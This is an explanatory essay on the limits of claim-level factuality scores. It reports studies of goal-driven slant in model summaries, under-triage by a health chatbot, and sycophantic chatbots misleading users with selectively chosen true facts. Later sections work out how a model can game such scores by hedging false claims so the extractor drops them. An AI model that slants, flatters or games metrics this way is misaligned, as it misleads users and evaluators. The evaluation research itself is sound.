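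The following example is constructed. Its facts come from Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, a set of test scenarios about imaginary products and policies. In one scenario, a 60-year-old client is comparing an investment called Fund F01 with other places for retirement savings. Suppose the client asks two chatbots whether to move everything into the fund, and both begin:

"Fund F01 returned 8.2% a year over the last three years. Its largest one-year fall in the past decade was 18%. Its annual expense ratio is 1.45%. It holds 140 securities across nine sectors."

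One chatbot then adds, "At your age, a fall like that would be hard to recover from. Keep your savings where they are." The other adds, "At your age, you still have time to recover from a fall like that. Move everything into the fund."

An extractor that follows VeriScore's or Claimify's rules should take the same four claims from each answer and drop the last two sentences as judgement and advice. The fund's fact sheet supports all four claims. The third row of the table shows the result if the cautious chatbot also misstates the expense ratio as 1.54%. The recall target, K, is 8.

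| Answer | Supported claims | Extracted claims | Precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep savings where they are | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Move everything into the fund | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Keep savings where they are, one wrong figure | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Swapping two digits in the fee lowers the score, but reversing the advice does not change it. For a client with $200,000, the misstated fee amounts to $180 a year, while another 18% fall would cost $36,000.

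Extracting the advice as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the fact sheet supports neither recommendation and both answers would lose the same number of points. To tell the answers apart, an assessor would have to know the client's other savings, retirement date and tolerance for losses, then judge which recommendation suits the client better.

### Accurate answers with a slant

Giannouris and colleagues tested whether real models produce answers like these, which keep the facts intact but change the message. Each of their 160 scenarios has six facts, three for a decision and three against it. A model summarises them twice for the same person. For the neutral version, the researchers tell the model to use only the supplied facts. For the other, they give it a role and a goal, such as raising enrolment in a health plan, but do not tell it to mislead anyone.

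The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. Across 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, summaries written under neutral instructions included 99.3% of favourable facts and 99.6% of unfavourable ones. Summaries written with a goal included 98.9% and 98.5%. Counting supported facts would have shown almost no difference between the two sets.

Having a goal did change how the facts were presented. A smaller model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and -1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.20 with a goal, equivalent to one mention in five moving one point in the institution's favour. The rise was statistically significant for all 12 configurations. Favourable facts also moved ahead of unfavourable ones, and this shift was significant for 11 of the 12.

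One model wrote two summaries for a family comparing health insurance plans. The neutral summary ends with a warning that the high spending limit and lack of out-of-network cover make costs unpredictable. The other, written with the goal of increasing enrolment, says the family would pay at most "just $8,900" a year, describes the emergency exception to the out-of-network rule as a "safety net", and urges them to enrol that day. Claimify's rules would remove "just" and the invitation to enrol.

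This pair differs somewhat from the constructed example. The promotional summary also states that the coverage restriction keeps premiums low, which the supplied facts don't mention, so a claim-level check could catch at least that addition. Giannouris and colleagues also told the neutral model, but not the promotional one, to use only the supplied facts. Part of the difference between the summaries may come from that instruction rather than the goal.

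Two annotators noticed the slant more often when it was strong. They compared the summaries in the 25 pairs with the largest measured change and the 25 with the smallest, without knowing which summary had a goal behind it. They said the goal-driven summary gave a better impression than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgements on the high-change pairs and 7 of 50 on the low-change pairs. This is reasonable support for the measure, though it comes from two people and the extremes of the range. In the other 22 judgements on the high-change pairs, the annotators did not pick the goal-driven summary as the more misleading one.

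### Sound explanations and unsafe advice

A model's advice can be worse than its facts even when nobody has instructed it to promote something. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, is a case with more serious consequences. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the tool 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. They compared its 960 recommendations with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

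In some of the emergencies the tool missed, the text around its advice was right. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the hospital system's own account of the study, describes an asthma case in which the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* adds that the tool sometimes justified such advice by pointing out that a breathless patient could still speak in full sentences. That observation may be accurate, but it was not a good enough reason to stay at home.

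A claim-level score would probably credit the tool for recognising the warning signs and leave its advice to wait unscored. This is an inference, since Ramaswamy and colleagues graded only the recommended level of care and did not calculate a factuality score. These accounts also don't show how many of the missed emergencies came with an accurate explanation.

When someone in the case description played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice would shift toward less urgent care were nearly 12 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The cases were written for a test, so the error rates may differ for real patients, who can leave out symptoms or answer follow-up questions. But the physicians could say which level of care was correct, so a recommendation can be graded even if no reference work lists it as a fact.

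### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In informational sycophancy, the chatbot accepts a false statement, such as an invented statistic, which a claim-level check should catch. In cognitive sycophancy, it endorses the user's interpretations, beliefs or value judgements without questioning them. A filter would normally drop an endorsement such as "You were right to walk out" as opinion.

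A chatbot's agreement can affect what people do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted that chatbot more and rated it as less biased.

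A chatbot can mislead people by agreeing with them, without stating an opinion or a falsehood. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave another example. For one group, it chose examples that fitted both the true rule and the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12. Another group saw random sets of even numbers.

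Every example in both groups was supposed to be a correct instance of the rule. Only 8.4% of the people who saw confirming examples found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random ones. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, its success rate would still have been about 25%. GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about examples did no better than the confirming version, at 5.9%. Contrary to one prediction, examples chosen to contradict a person's guess did not significantly improve on the confirming ones (14.1% versus 8.4%).

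Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied the same mechanism by simulation. Their simulated user is unsure which of two views is true and updates perfectly on each fact. In every round, the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each has a 40% chance of pointing toward the false view. A chatbot that picks at random supports the false view 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced that view, a chatbot that looks for a true fact in its favour will find one with probability

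1 − (0.6)² = 0.64

Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5. A user who starts undecided becomes 99% sure of it once misleading facts outnumber the others by 12. Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true facts made this outcome less common but didn't prevent it. Real people don't reason like the simulated user, so the result shows only that this can happen without a single false claim.

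These two studies concern the selection of facts, so a better filter for opinions would not have helped. They show a weakness in factual precision itself, since a chatbot that tells its user only convenient truths would score 100%.

### How uncheckable opinion affects readers

Readers need to tell facts from opinions to apply a factuality score only to the facts and judge the advice for themselves, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. beSpacific's *Fact-opinion differentiation* reproduces the abstract of a paper by Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak, who asked people to sort statements into facts and opinions. People made more mistakes than correct choices. Some mistakes were random and others were due to partisan bias. People with more political knowledge and experience did better.

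Opinions in a message can also make fact-checks of it less effective. Communication researchers tested fact-checks in three experiments on messages about gun policy, with 152, 561 and 389 participants. The fact-checks corrected people's beliefs less well when the original message mixed factual claims with opinions, and their success depended on whether people could tell the two apart. The last experiment suggested that the obstacle was mainly motivation, since people seemed able to recognise the factual claims but less willing to do so when the message suited their politics.

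Even if every claim in a chatbot's answer is checked correctly, the opinions around those claims may still influence the user. The experiments used political messages, though, and people may be less defensive about a chatbot's advice on a knee problem or a pension.

Readers also use opinions to learn about whoever expressed them. Across 13 pre-registered experiments with 7,510 participants, Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, found that people remembered the sources of opinions more accurately than the sources of facts. They argue that an opinion reveals more about its source than a fact does. If the same holds for chatbots, the sentences a filter removes could considerably affect how users see a chatbot. However, Mirny and Spiller did not measure whether people followed anyone's advice.

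### Was the score ever meant to cover advice?

Developers of these scores can fairly reply that they set out to measure whether a text's factual claims have support, and that leaving out other content isn't a failure. The FActScore and VeriScore papers both state limits on what their scores cover.

This reply settles what the score means, but the score can still mislead people who use it to judge something broader. The VeriScore paper mostly avoids this. It says that GPT-4o produced the most factually supported text on average, which the results show, but its abstract calls GPT-4o "the best-performing model overall". That ranking comes from an average that weights chat and biographies equally, although VeriScore finds fewer than half as many claims per sentence in chat. On chat alone, GPT-4o scored 51.5, behind Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model that scored 54.8 but came tenth overall.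 Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday advice could easily mistake the overall ranking for a guide to which one to use.

The excluded content also matters in other uses. In the peer reviews that *Peerify* checks, a reviewer's opinion of a paper's importance may matter more to an editor than any factual remark. When developers train models on factuality scores, as in *FactAlign*, a score that omits advice does not reward the model for sound advice, so developers need another measure for it.

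The VeriScore paper doesn't show how much of most models' answers the scores cover. It reports the number of claims per sentence for each task, but only for text written by GPT-4, one of the 16 models it ranks, and in a separate table from the scores.

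## Can predictions and hedged statements be scored instead of dropped?

Many of the predictions that filters remove can be checked against later events, and many of the hedged statements can be checked against present evidence. Claimify's rules removed the hope that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize transplantation" and the warning that some organisms "may not survive much longer" without conservation, just as they remove opinions. But unlike the opinion that technological progress should be inclusive, which no event can confirm or refute, the warning can be checked later by seeing whether the organisms survive.

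### When someone else makes the prediction

The same rules keep a prediction if the writer attributes it to someone. In one example from Claimify's instructions, by Metropolitansky and Larson, some economists expect a regulation to double production costs immediately, while others predict a gradual increase. The correct output is the whole sentence, unchanged. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) make the rule explicit in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, where they trained a small model to split sentences into claims. Their prompt counts "X predicts Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative, but excludes speculation without a named speaker.

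Checking the attribution is worthwhile, because a language model can invent a forecast and credit it to a central bank, but the check doesn't test whether the forecast is accurate. Suppose an answer says, "The central bank predicts that inflation will fall below 2% by December." A search finds the bank's announcement, and the verifier marks the claim as supported. If inflation is 4% in December, the claim is still supported, because the bank did predict a fall. An attributed forecast can therefore raise an answer's precision even if it turns out to be wrong. If the chatbot had made the same forecast itself, the extractor would have dropped it, and it would not have affected the score.

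Vague attributions are especially easy to support. For the sentence about production costs, a verifier needs to find only a few economists on each side, and the reader still doesn't know which outcome to expect.

Sometimes it's unclear whose forecast a sentence contains. Claimify set aside the sentence about solar power dominating the American grid partly because of the missing year, and partly because it began "According to CNN" and the forecast at the end could have been CNN's or the writer's own. The forecast would probably have passed as a report of what CNN said if it was CNN's, but it would have been speculation if it was the writer's, even though the prospects for solar power are the same in both cases.

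A statement about the future also becomes a statement about the present when it describes a plan or schedule. In another of Claimify's examples, the extractor keeps "aims to double customer satisfaction by the end of the year" as a claim about a project's aim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked the summaries that Google places above its search results against the pages they cite. One summary gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. The verifier classed this as vaguely supported, partly because of a page about the 2025 ceremony. Published pages are the right evidence for a schedule, but they can't show when the ceremony ended.

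Not every recent pipeline would accept an attributed prediction. The annotators who checked claim extraction for Xu and colleagues counted a claim as faulty if it was about the source rather than the world. "The cited article predicts lower inflation" would probably break that rule, although it fits the rule in Magomere and colleagues' prompt.

### Which statements have to wait

Words such as "may" and "will" appear in several kinds of statement, only some of which can't be checked until a future event happens. The examples in this table are invented.

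| Kind of statement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | "Solar power will supply over half of US electricity in 2035." | The figures for 2035 |
| Undated possibility | "Stem cells could transform surgery." | Nothing, as worded |
| Conditional | "Without protection, this frog will be extinct by 2040." | The frog's fate, if nobody protects it |
| Hedge on a present fact | "The museum's main building probably opened in 1885." | A reference work, today |

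Of the four, only the dated forecast both requires waiting and can be scored once its date passes. No outcome can count against the undated possibility, because "could" allows for the event not happening and there is no deadline. A writer who wants a checkable claim can replace it with a narrower one about the present, such as that surgeons have already used stem cells in a particular trial.

If conservationists do protect the frog, the conditional can't be tested, and a forecasting competition would normally cancel the question. Population counts from places where the frog has no protection can still provide evidence for or against it. Magomere and colleagues' prompt excludes hypotheticals but also lists "If X, then Y" among the relationships that claims should preserve, so a model could reasonably exclude a conditional or keep it. If the extractor turned a conditional into a flat prediction,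 the penalty in training could be small. Qualifiers such as conditions and dates have a weight of only 0.15 in the training reward, so a claim that met every other criterion would still earn 0.85 out of 1.

The ending that Claimify cut from the sentence about organisms contains a hedge and a condition and gives no date, so removing the word "may" would not have made it checkable.

The case for dropping a hedged statement is much weaker when the fact can already be checked. A verifier can look up when a museum opened whether or not the sentence says "probably". But if the verifier checks only the date, "probably 1885" gains or loses as much as "certainly 1885". It would be better to use a score that accounts for the stated confidence, as forecasters have long done.

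### Scoring a forecast after the event

The Brier score compares a probability with what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Researchers average the score over many forecasts.

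Honest forecasters do best under this rule. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for stating p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises it to 0.30, and a forecast of 50% raises it to 0.25. The score therefore penalizes both exaggeration and excessive caution.

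To make a prediction scorable, a report must state an event, a date and a probability. The solar forecast that Claimify set aside lacks all three. "Dominate" could mean supplying the largest share of electricity or more than half of it, "as early as" sets no deadline, and "could" gives no probability. A scorable version would be "There is a 20% chance that solar power will supply more than half of US electricity in 2035, according to official annual figures." Naming the source in advance prevents a dispute about whose figures count.

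The verifier must then use evidence from the right period. Magomere and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted a claim that the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker was a free agent "as of March 2023". The retrieved text described him as a free agent at earlier times but didn't mention that month. A verifier that made the same mistake on a forecast could judge it using evidence from before the event.

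The formula works equally well for a hedged claim about an existing fact. If a chatbot is 70% sure that the museum opened in 1885, the scorer can look up o in a reference work immediately. If the search finds nothing decisive, o has no value, so the claim has to stay unscored or be counted separately.

Magomere and colleagues already use the Brier score in training, but they apply it to their verifier's confidence, so a writer's "probably" still has no effect on the result. The verifier estimates the probability that each claim in a sentence is supported. One version of the training reward combines these probabilities using the geometric mean, then compares the combined probability with the sentence's known label, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. For example, two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 combine to 0.6. If the sentence is supported, the reward is 1 − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.84.

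### Forecasts from prose and forecasts from a calculation

Several benchmarks, including ForecastBench, ProphetArena and FutureX, now test AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) used FutureX and questions from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. The questions resolved in April and May 2026, with 831 for the two OpenAI models in the study and 709 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

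The usual forecasting agent searches the web, discusses the evidence in prose and then attaches a probability. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can see how the evidence led to the number. Their alternative, AuditForecast, makes the agent work in three steps:

1. The agent chooses a quantitative model where one suits the question, such as a model of past returns for a question about a share price, and calculates a base probability.
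2. It looks for relevant facts that the model leaves out, and merges or discards any that overlap.
3. It gives each remaining factor a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes the event less likely.

The multipliers apply to the odds, p / (1 − p). For example, a base probability of 40% is odds of 0.67. A factor with a multiplier of 1.5 raises the odds to 1, a probability of 50%, and another with a multiplier of 0.8 lowers them to 0.8, or about 44%. Multiplying assumes that the factors are independent once the outcome is known. The multipliers are the language model's own estimates, so the result depends partly on judgement even though the arithmetic is exact.

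The table gives average Brier scores. The last column shows the score of the market price at the time of each forecast.

| Model and questions | Prose forecast | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4, FutureX | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
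| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, FutureX | 0.1223 | 0.1211 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, FutureX | 0.1671 | 0.1324 | n/a |

AuditForecast did better than the prose forecast in all nine comparisons, but the gain varied widely. On FutureX, it was only 1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 28% for GPT-5.4. More than half of the 28% gain came from a group of questions that, judging by the averages, makes up about a tenth of the set. The prose forecasts scored 0.288 on that group, worse than always predicting 50%. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.25 with either method, and so did the market. Newer models have come out since, so the absolute scores may be out of date.

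Both methods end with a probability, so both can be scored. The comparison therefore doesn't cover reports without a number, which are the kind a factuality filter usually processes. The calculation is most useful after the event, when a reader can see whether a bad forecast came from the base probability or one of the multipliers.

### Grading the assumptions first

Evaluators can assess the reasoning behind a forecast before its outcome is known. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) assess the reasoning in reports on company shares and also check the forecasts against outcomes. They collected professional analysts' reports on 25 large American companies from two quarters of 2025 and had four AI research agents write reports on the same companies. Such reports forecast revenue and profit, set a target share price, and recommend buying, holding or selling.

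A language model first grades each report's assumptions from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Good assumptions are explicit and justified, specify an amount and a period, fit the rest of the analysis, and come with alternative scenarios. The model can grade them without knowing what happens later. If a report assumes 8% revenue growth for two years because of a new product, a reader can dispute the 8% straight away.

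Once the results are known, Haque and colleagues measure the forecasts' percentage error and check whether the share price moved in the direction of the recommendation. The table shows the early grades next to the later results for analysts from one of the two firms in the study.

| Author | Grade for assumptions | Error in financial forecasts | Correct recommendations after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
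| Gemini | 2.00 | 23.1% | 61.9% |
| Professional analysts | 1.91 | 17.1% | 53.3% |
| Perplexity | 1.90 | 27.6% | 71.8% |
| Grok | 1.70 | 17.5% | 61.8% |
| OpenAI | 1.45 | 21.5% | 76.9% |

The grades for assumptions don't predict the results here. Perplexity's agent had nearly the same grade as the analysts but the largest forecast error, while OpenAI's had the lowest grade but the best record on recommendations. Five authors are too few to rule out a link, and none of the grades is above "fair", but there is no basis yet for using the grade as a substitute for the outcome. The grade is useful as a measure of how easily a reader could examine a forecast, which is different from its accuracy.

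The recommendation figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. They exclude "hold" recommendations, which imply no direction, so this measure too leaves out some content. The percentages are consistent with 20 correct calls out of 26 for OpenAI's agent and 16 out of 30 for the analysts. If those are the counts, a few stocks account for the gap.

The grades depend heavily on which model assigns them. Haque and colleagues compared three models with human experts on reports about eight companies. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%. The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge, but these rates cover all four qualities it graded, including coherence and depth, so they don't show how well it judges assumptions.

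### Do uncertainty words match a model's confidence?

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so that 70% of the statements they make with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration applies to claims about present facts as well as forecasts, but measuring it requires numerical probabilities, and chatbots mostly write "probably" or "I think" instead. If a model used "probably" only for statements that were right about 70% of the time, a scorer could learn to treat the word as 70% confidence.

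Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested a weaker requirement: that a model use each hedging word consistently for one level of its own confidence, whatever the word means to people. They estimated confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and having another model judge whether the new answers contradicted the original statement. If two answers in ten contradict it, confidence is 0.8. Averaging these scores over every sentence that contains "probably" gives the model's typical confidence when it uses that word.

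They did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Within one set, a word's typical confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When they applied the same value to a different set, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If "probably" meant 80% confidence in one set, GPT-5's confidence when it used the word in another set would differ from 80% by about 26 percentage points on average.

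The words were also close together in meaning. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the words' typical confidence was 16% of the average, so if the average were 75%, most words would lie within about 12 points of it. For many models, the presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than the choice of hedge. Most models ranked the words similarly from one set of questions to another, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more (1 means an identical order). But the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

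These results make a fixed table of conversions, such as "probably" = 70%, a poor basis for scoring. Each model would need its own table for each subject, and even that would capture only the model's confidence, not its accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is fully confident by this measure. Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one uncertainty word per sentence, and only when unsure, so hedging in ordinary answers may be less orderly.

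Readers also interpret these words differently. Liu and Cohan point out that earlier studies comparing models' use of the words with people's didn't allow for people reading a word differently in different contexts. Suppose one scorer takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%. The forecast's Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.02 respectively if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.72 if it doesn't. The simplest solution is to ask the chatbot for a probability, though someone would still have to test whether its probabilities are calibrated.

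### How many forecasts, and how long a wait?

A Brier score is very weak evidence of the quality of a single answer. Most chatbot answers contain a few forecasts at most, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will score 0.49 three times in ten, when the event doesn't happen. The score is useful for evaluating a system over many answers, whereas factual precision can at least be calculated for one.

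Testing calibration also takes many forecasts. Out of 20 independent forecasts at 70%, a calibrated forecaster will get 14 right on average, but any number from 10 to 18 (50% to 90%) would be unsurprising. With 200 forecasts, the range is roughly 127 to 153 (64% to 76%). Forecasts that depend on the same election or the same share-price movement provide less evidence, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

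Researchers get enough cases by choosing questions that close quickly. Haque and colleagues waited three and six months to check share prices, and many of Cao and colleagues' questions were about shares, cryptocurrencies and sport. A forecast about regenerative medicine could take decades to check, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. A good record on quick questions doesn't show how far to trust such slow forecasts, because skill at forecasting share prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting medical progress.

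Hedged statements about present facts are more practical to score than predictions, because a developer can collect hundreds from existing answers and check them the same day. An extractor would have to keep the claim for the verifier to judge and separately record the stated confidence for use in the Brier score.

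## Does the exclusion reward evasive answers?

In principle, the exclusion rewards evasive answers. If an extractor drops hedged statements, a model can raise its score by adding "may" to the claims it is most likely to get wrong, and readers will still see those claims. The size of the reward is easy to calculate, but it is much less clear whether models learn to exploit it, because published training experiments mostly measure how accurate and long answers become, not how often they contain hedges.

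### What a hedge is worth

Suppose a chatbot's answer about a herbal tea makes eight checkable claims. Six are true, and the two false ones are that the tea lowers blood pressure and that it prevents colds. With K set at 8, precision and recall are both 0.75, so F1@8 is also 0.75. If the chatbot instead writes that the tea "may lower blood pressure" and "could help prevent colds", an extractor can drop both statements as speculation, which raises precision to 1.

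| What the chatbot does with the two false claims | S | T | P | R | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States them as facts | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Softens them, and the extractor drops them | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Deletes them | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Replaces them with true claims | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Softening false claims gets the same score as deleting them, although softened claims still leave the reader with the bad suggestion. Replacing them with true claims gets a higher score, but the model has to be able to produce those claims.

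An honest hedge raises the score as much as an evasive one, because scoring doesn't compare the hedge with the evidence or with the model's confidence. If good studies of the tea disagreed, "may lower blood pressure" would be a fair summary, and penalizing it would push the model to overstate the evidence.

The gain also depends on how the extractor handles hedged claims. If it removes only "may", the verifier rejects both claims and the score stays at 0.75. If it keeps the hedged wording, a lenient verifier might accept "may lower blood pressure" because it finds the claim on one website, and the score could reach 1.

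The formula shows which claims are worth hedging. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S / (T + K). Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected score only if

p > S / (T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1@K. For the tea answer with only its six true claims, it is 6/14, or about 0.43. A model that maximised its score would therefore state a claim it thought 50% likely to pass and hedge one it thought 40% likely.

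The threshold is much higher once an answer has K supported claims, because recall can't rise further. If all eight claims in an answer are true, a ninth that is 95% likely to be true can't raise the score and might lower it. The incentive to hedge is therefore strongest in long answers that have already reached K.

### What limits the gain

The recall term penalizes a model for hedging everything. If the chatbot hedged three of the six true claims along with the false ones, F1@8 would fall to 0.55. But recall does not penalize hedging only the false claims, since they never counted toward it.

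VeriScore's target, K, would also fall if all the models in a comparison became vaguer, because their median claim count would drop. The vaguer answers would then be penalized less. Amatya and colleagues avoided this by fixing K in advance, at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions.

A model can also reach the target with true claims that don't help the user. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two-fifths of biographies from models that gave long answers. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. The real drop is probably smaller, because when human checkers agreed with each other about a removal, they confirmed it only 55% of the time.

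An answer with no supported claims scores zero, so complete evasion is not rewarded. An answer with a single supported claim avoids the zero, but the recall term limits its F1@8 to 0.22.

FACTS Grounding, which checks answers against a supplied document, also tests for vagueness directly. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a short answer can avoid the user's question and still be fully accurate. Three judge models therefore check whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request, and answers that fail this check count as inaccurate. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but the answer doesn't give a reason for the fall.

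This rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It is lenient by design, because an answer is disqualified only if all three judges find it ineligible. On a test set of 450 answers, each judge seems to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. The paper doesn't say whether its error rates refer to eligible or ineligible answers, but if they referred to eligible ones, the benchmark should have reported far more disqualifications. If the rates do refer to ineligible answers, the three judges together could have caught at most 19% of them.

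The softened tea answer would pass the eligibility rule because it addresses the question. It might still fail the benchmark's accuracy check, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail. The instructions for two of the three judges exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers from needing support, but they don't mention statements hedged with "may". An answer phrased as an opinion, such as "In my opinion, this tea is good for your blood pressure", would have a better chance of passing.

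| Evasive answer | Recall term | Zero rule | Eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softens only its false claims | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Softens most of its true claims too | Catches it | Misses it | May catch it, if little of substance remains |
| Contains only opinion and generalities | Catches it | Catches it | May catch it |
| Replaces the hard part with true but irrelevant facts | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |

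*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test for questions about images. Annotators list the facts that a satisfactory answer must contain, and a model has to supply them without contradicting anything. Filler and generalities don't help, because the score depends on those particular facts and not on the number of claims. However, annotators have to write a separate list for every question.

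### Training a model to soften or omit

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, made softening part of a training method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used VeriScore to rate each reasoning step by the share of its claims that had support, and labelled the step reliable, unreliable or, if it contained nothing checkable, non-verifiable.

GPT-5 then revised each answer. The researchers told it to state without hedging what the reliable steps supported, and to downplay, soften or omit anything that depended on unreliable steps. It could use non-verifiable sentences to keep the answer coherent, but not as a basis for factual statements. The researchers then trained the models on the labelled reasoning and the revised answers.

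A careful writer does much the same, stating well-supported claims plainly and qualifying or cutting the rest. Both kinds of edit can also raise VeriScore, because removing a hedge from a true claim lets the extractor count it, and adding one to a false claim may cause the extractor to drop it.

The best results came from a lenient threshold, which counted a step as reliable if at least 40% to 50% of its claims had support. GPT-5 could therefore be treating a step as fully correct when half its claims lacked evidence. The low threshold suits the score, since F1@K also rewards stating claims that are less than 50% likely to pass.

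The table shows average scores on five benchmarks before and after this training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 64.1 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 60.6 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 73.1 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 → 65.3 | 63.2 → 69.2 | 55.8 → 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |

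Precision rose for every model. Recall fell for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models, perhaps partly because the Llama models first needed extra training to reason at all.

These gains show that a model can learn to make fewer unsupported claims while keeping most of its supported ones, but they don't show how it removed the unsupported ones. It could delete a false claim, which helps the reader, or add "may" so that the extractor drops the claim, which raises precision by the same amount but leaves the suggestion in the answer. Luo and colleagues didn't report how many hedges the answers contained before and after training.

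Deletion probably accounts for most of the change, since the Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, far more than softening alone would explain. Luo and colleagues also changed some of the labels at random. Marking reliable steps as unreliable made the answers shorter, and the reverse change made them longer.

Recall fell by at most about 6 points for the Qwen models, so most of the text missing from their shorter answers contributed little to recall. That text could have been false, repetitive or beyond the target of K claims. It could also have been useful advice, which VeriScore doesn't count.

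VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a kind of claim that it doesn't count could be missed in both. In tests that Luo and colleagues ran without VeriScore, the trained models also did better on short factual questions, and judges usually preferred their chat answers for fluency, coherence and accuracy. These results make it less likely that the gains are only an artifact of VeriScore, but none of these tests measured false claims phrased as hedged suggestions. Researchers could measure them by checking both hedged and unhedged statements in a sample of the trained models' answers.

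### Five training methods on one benchmark

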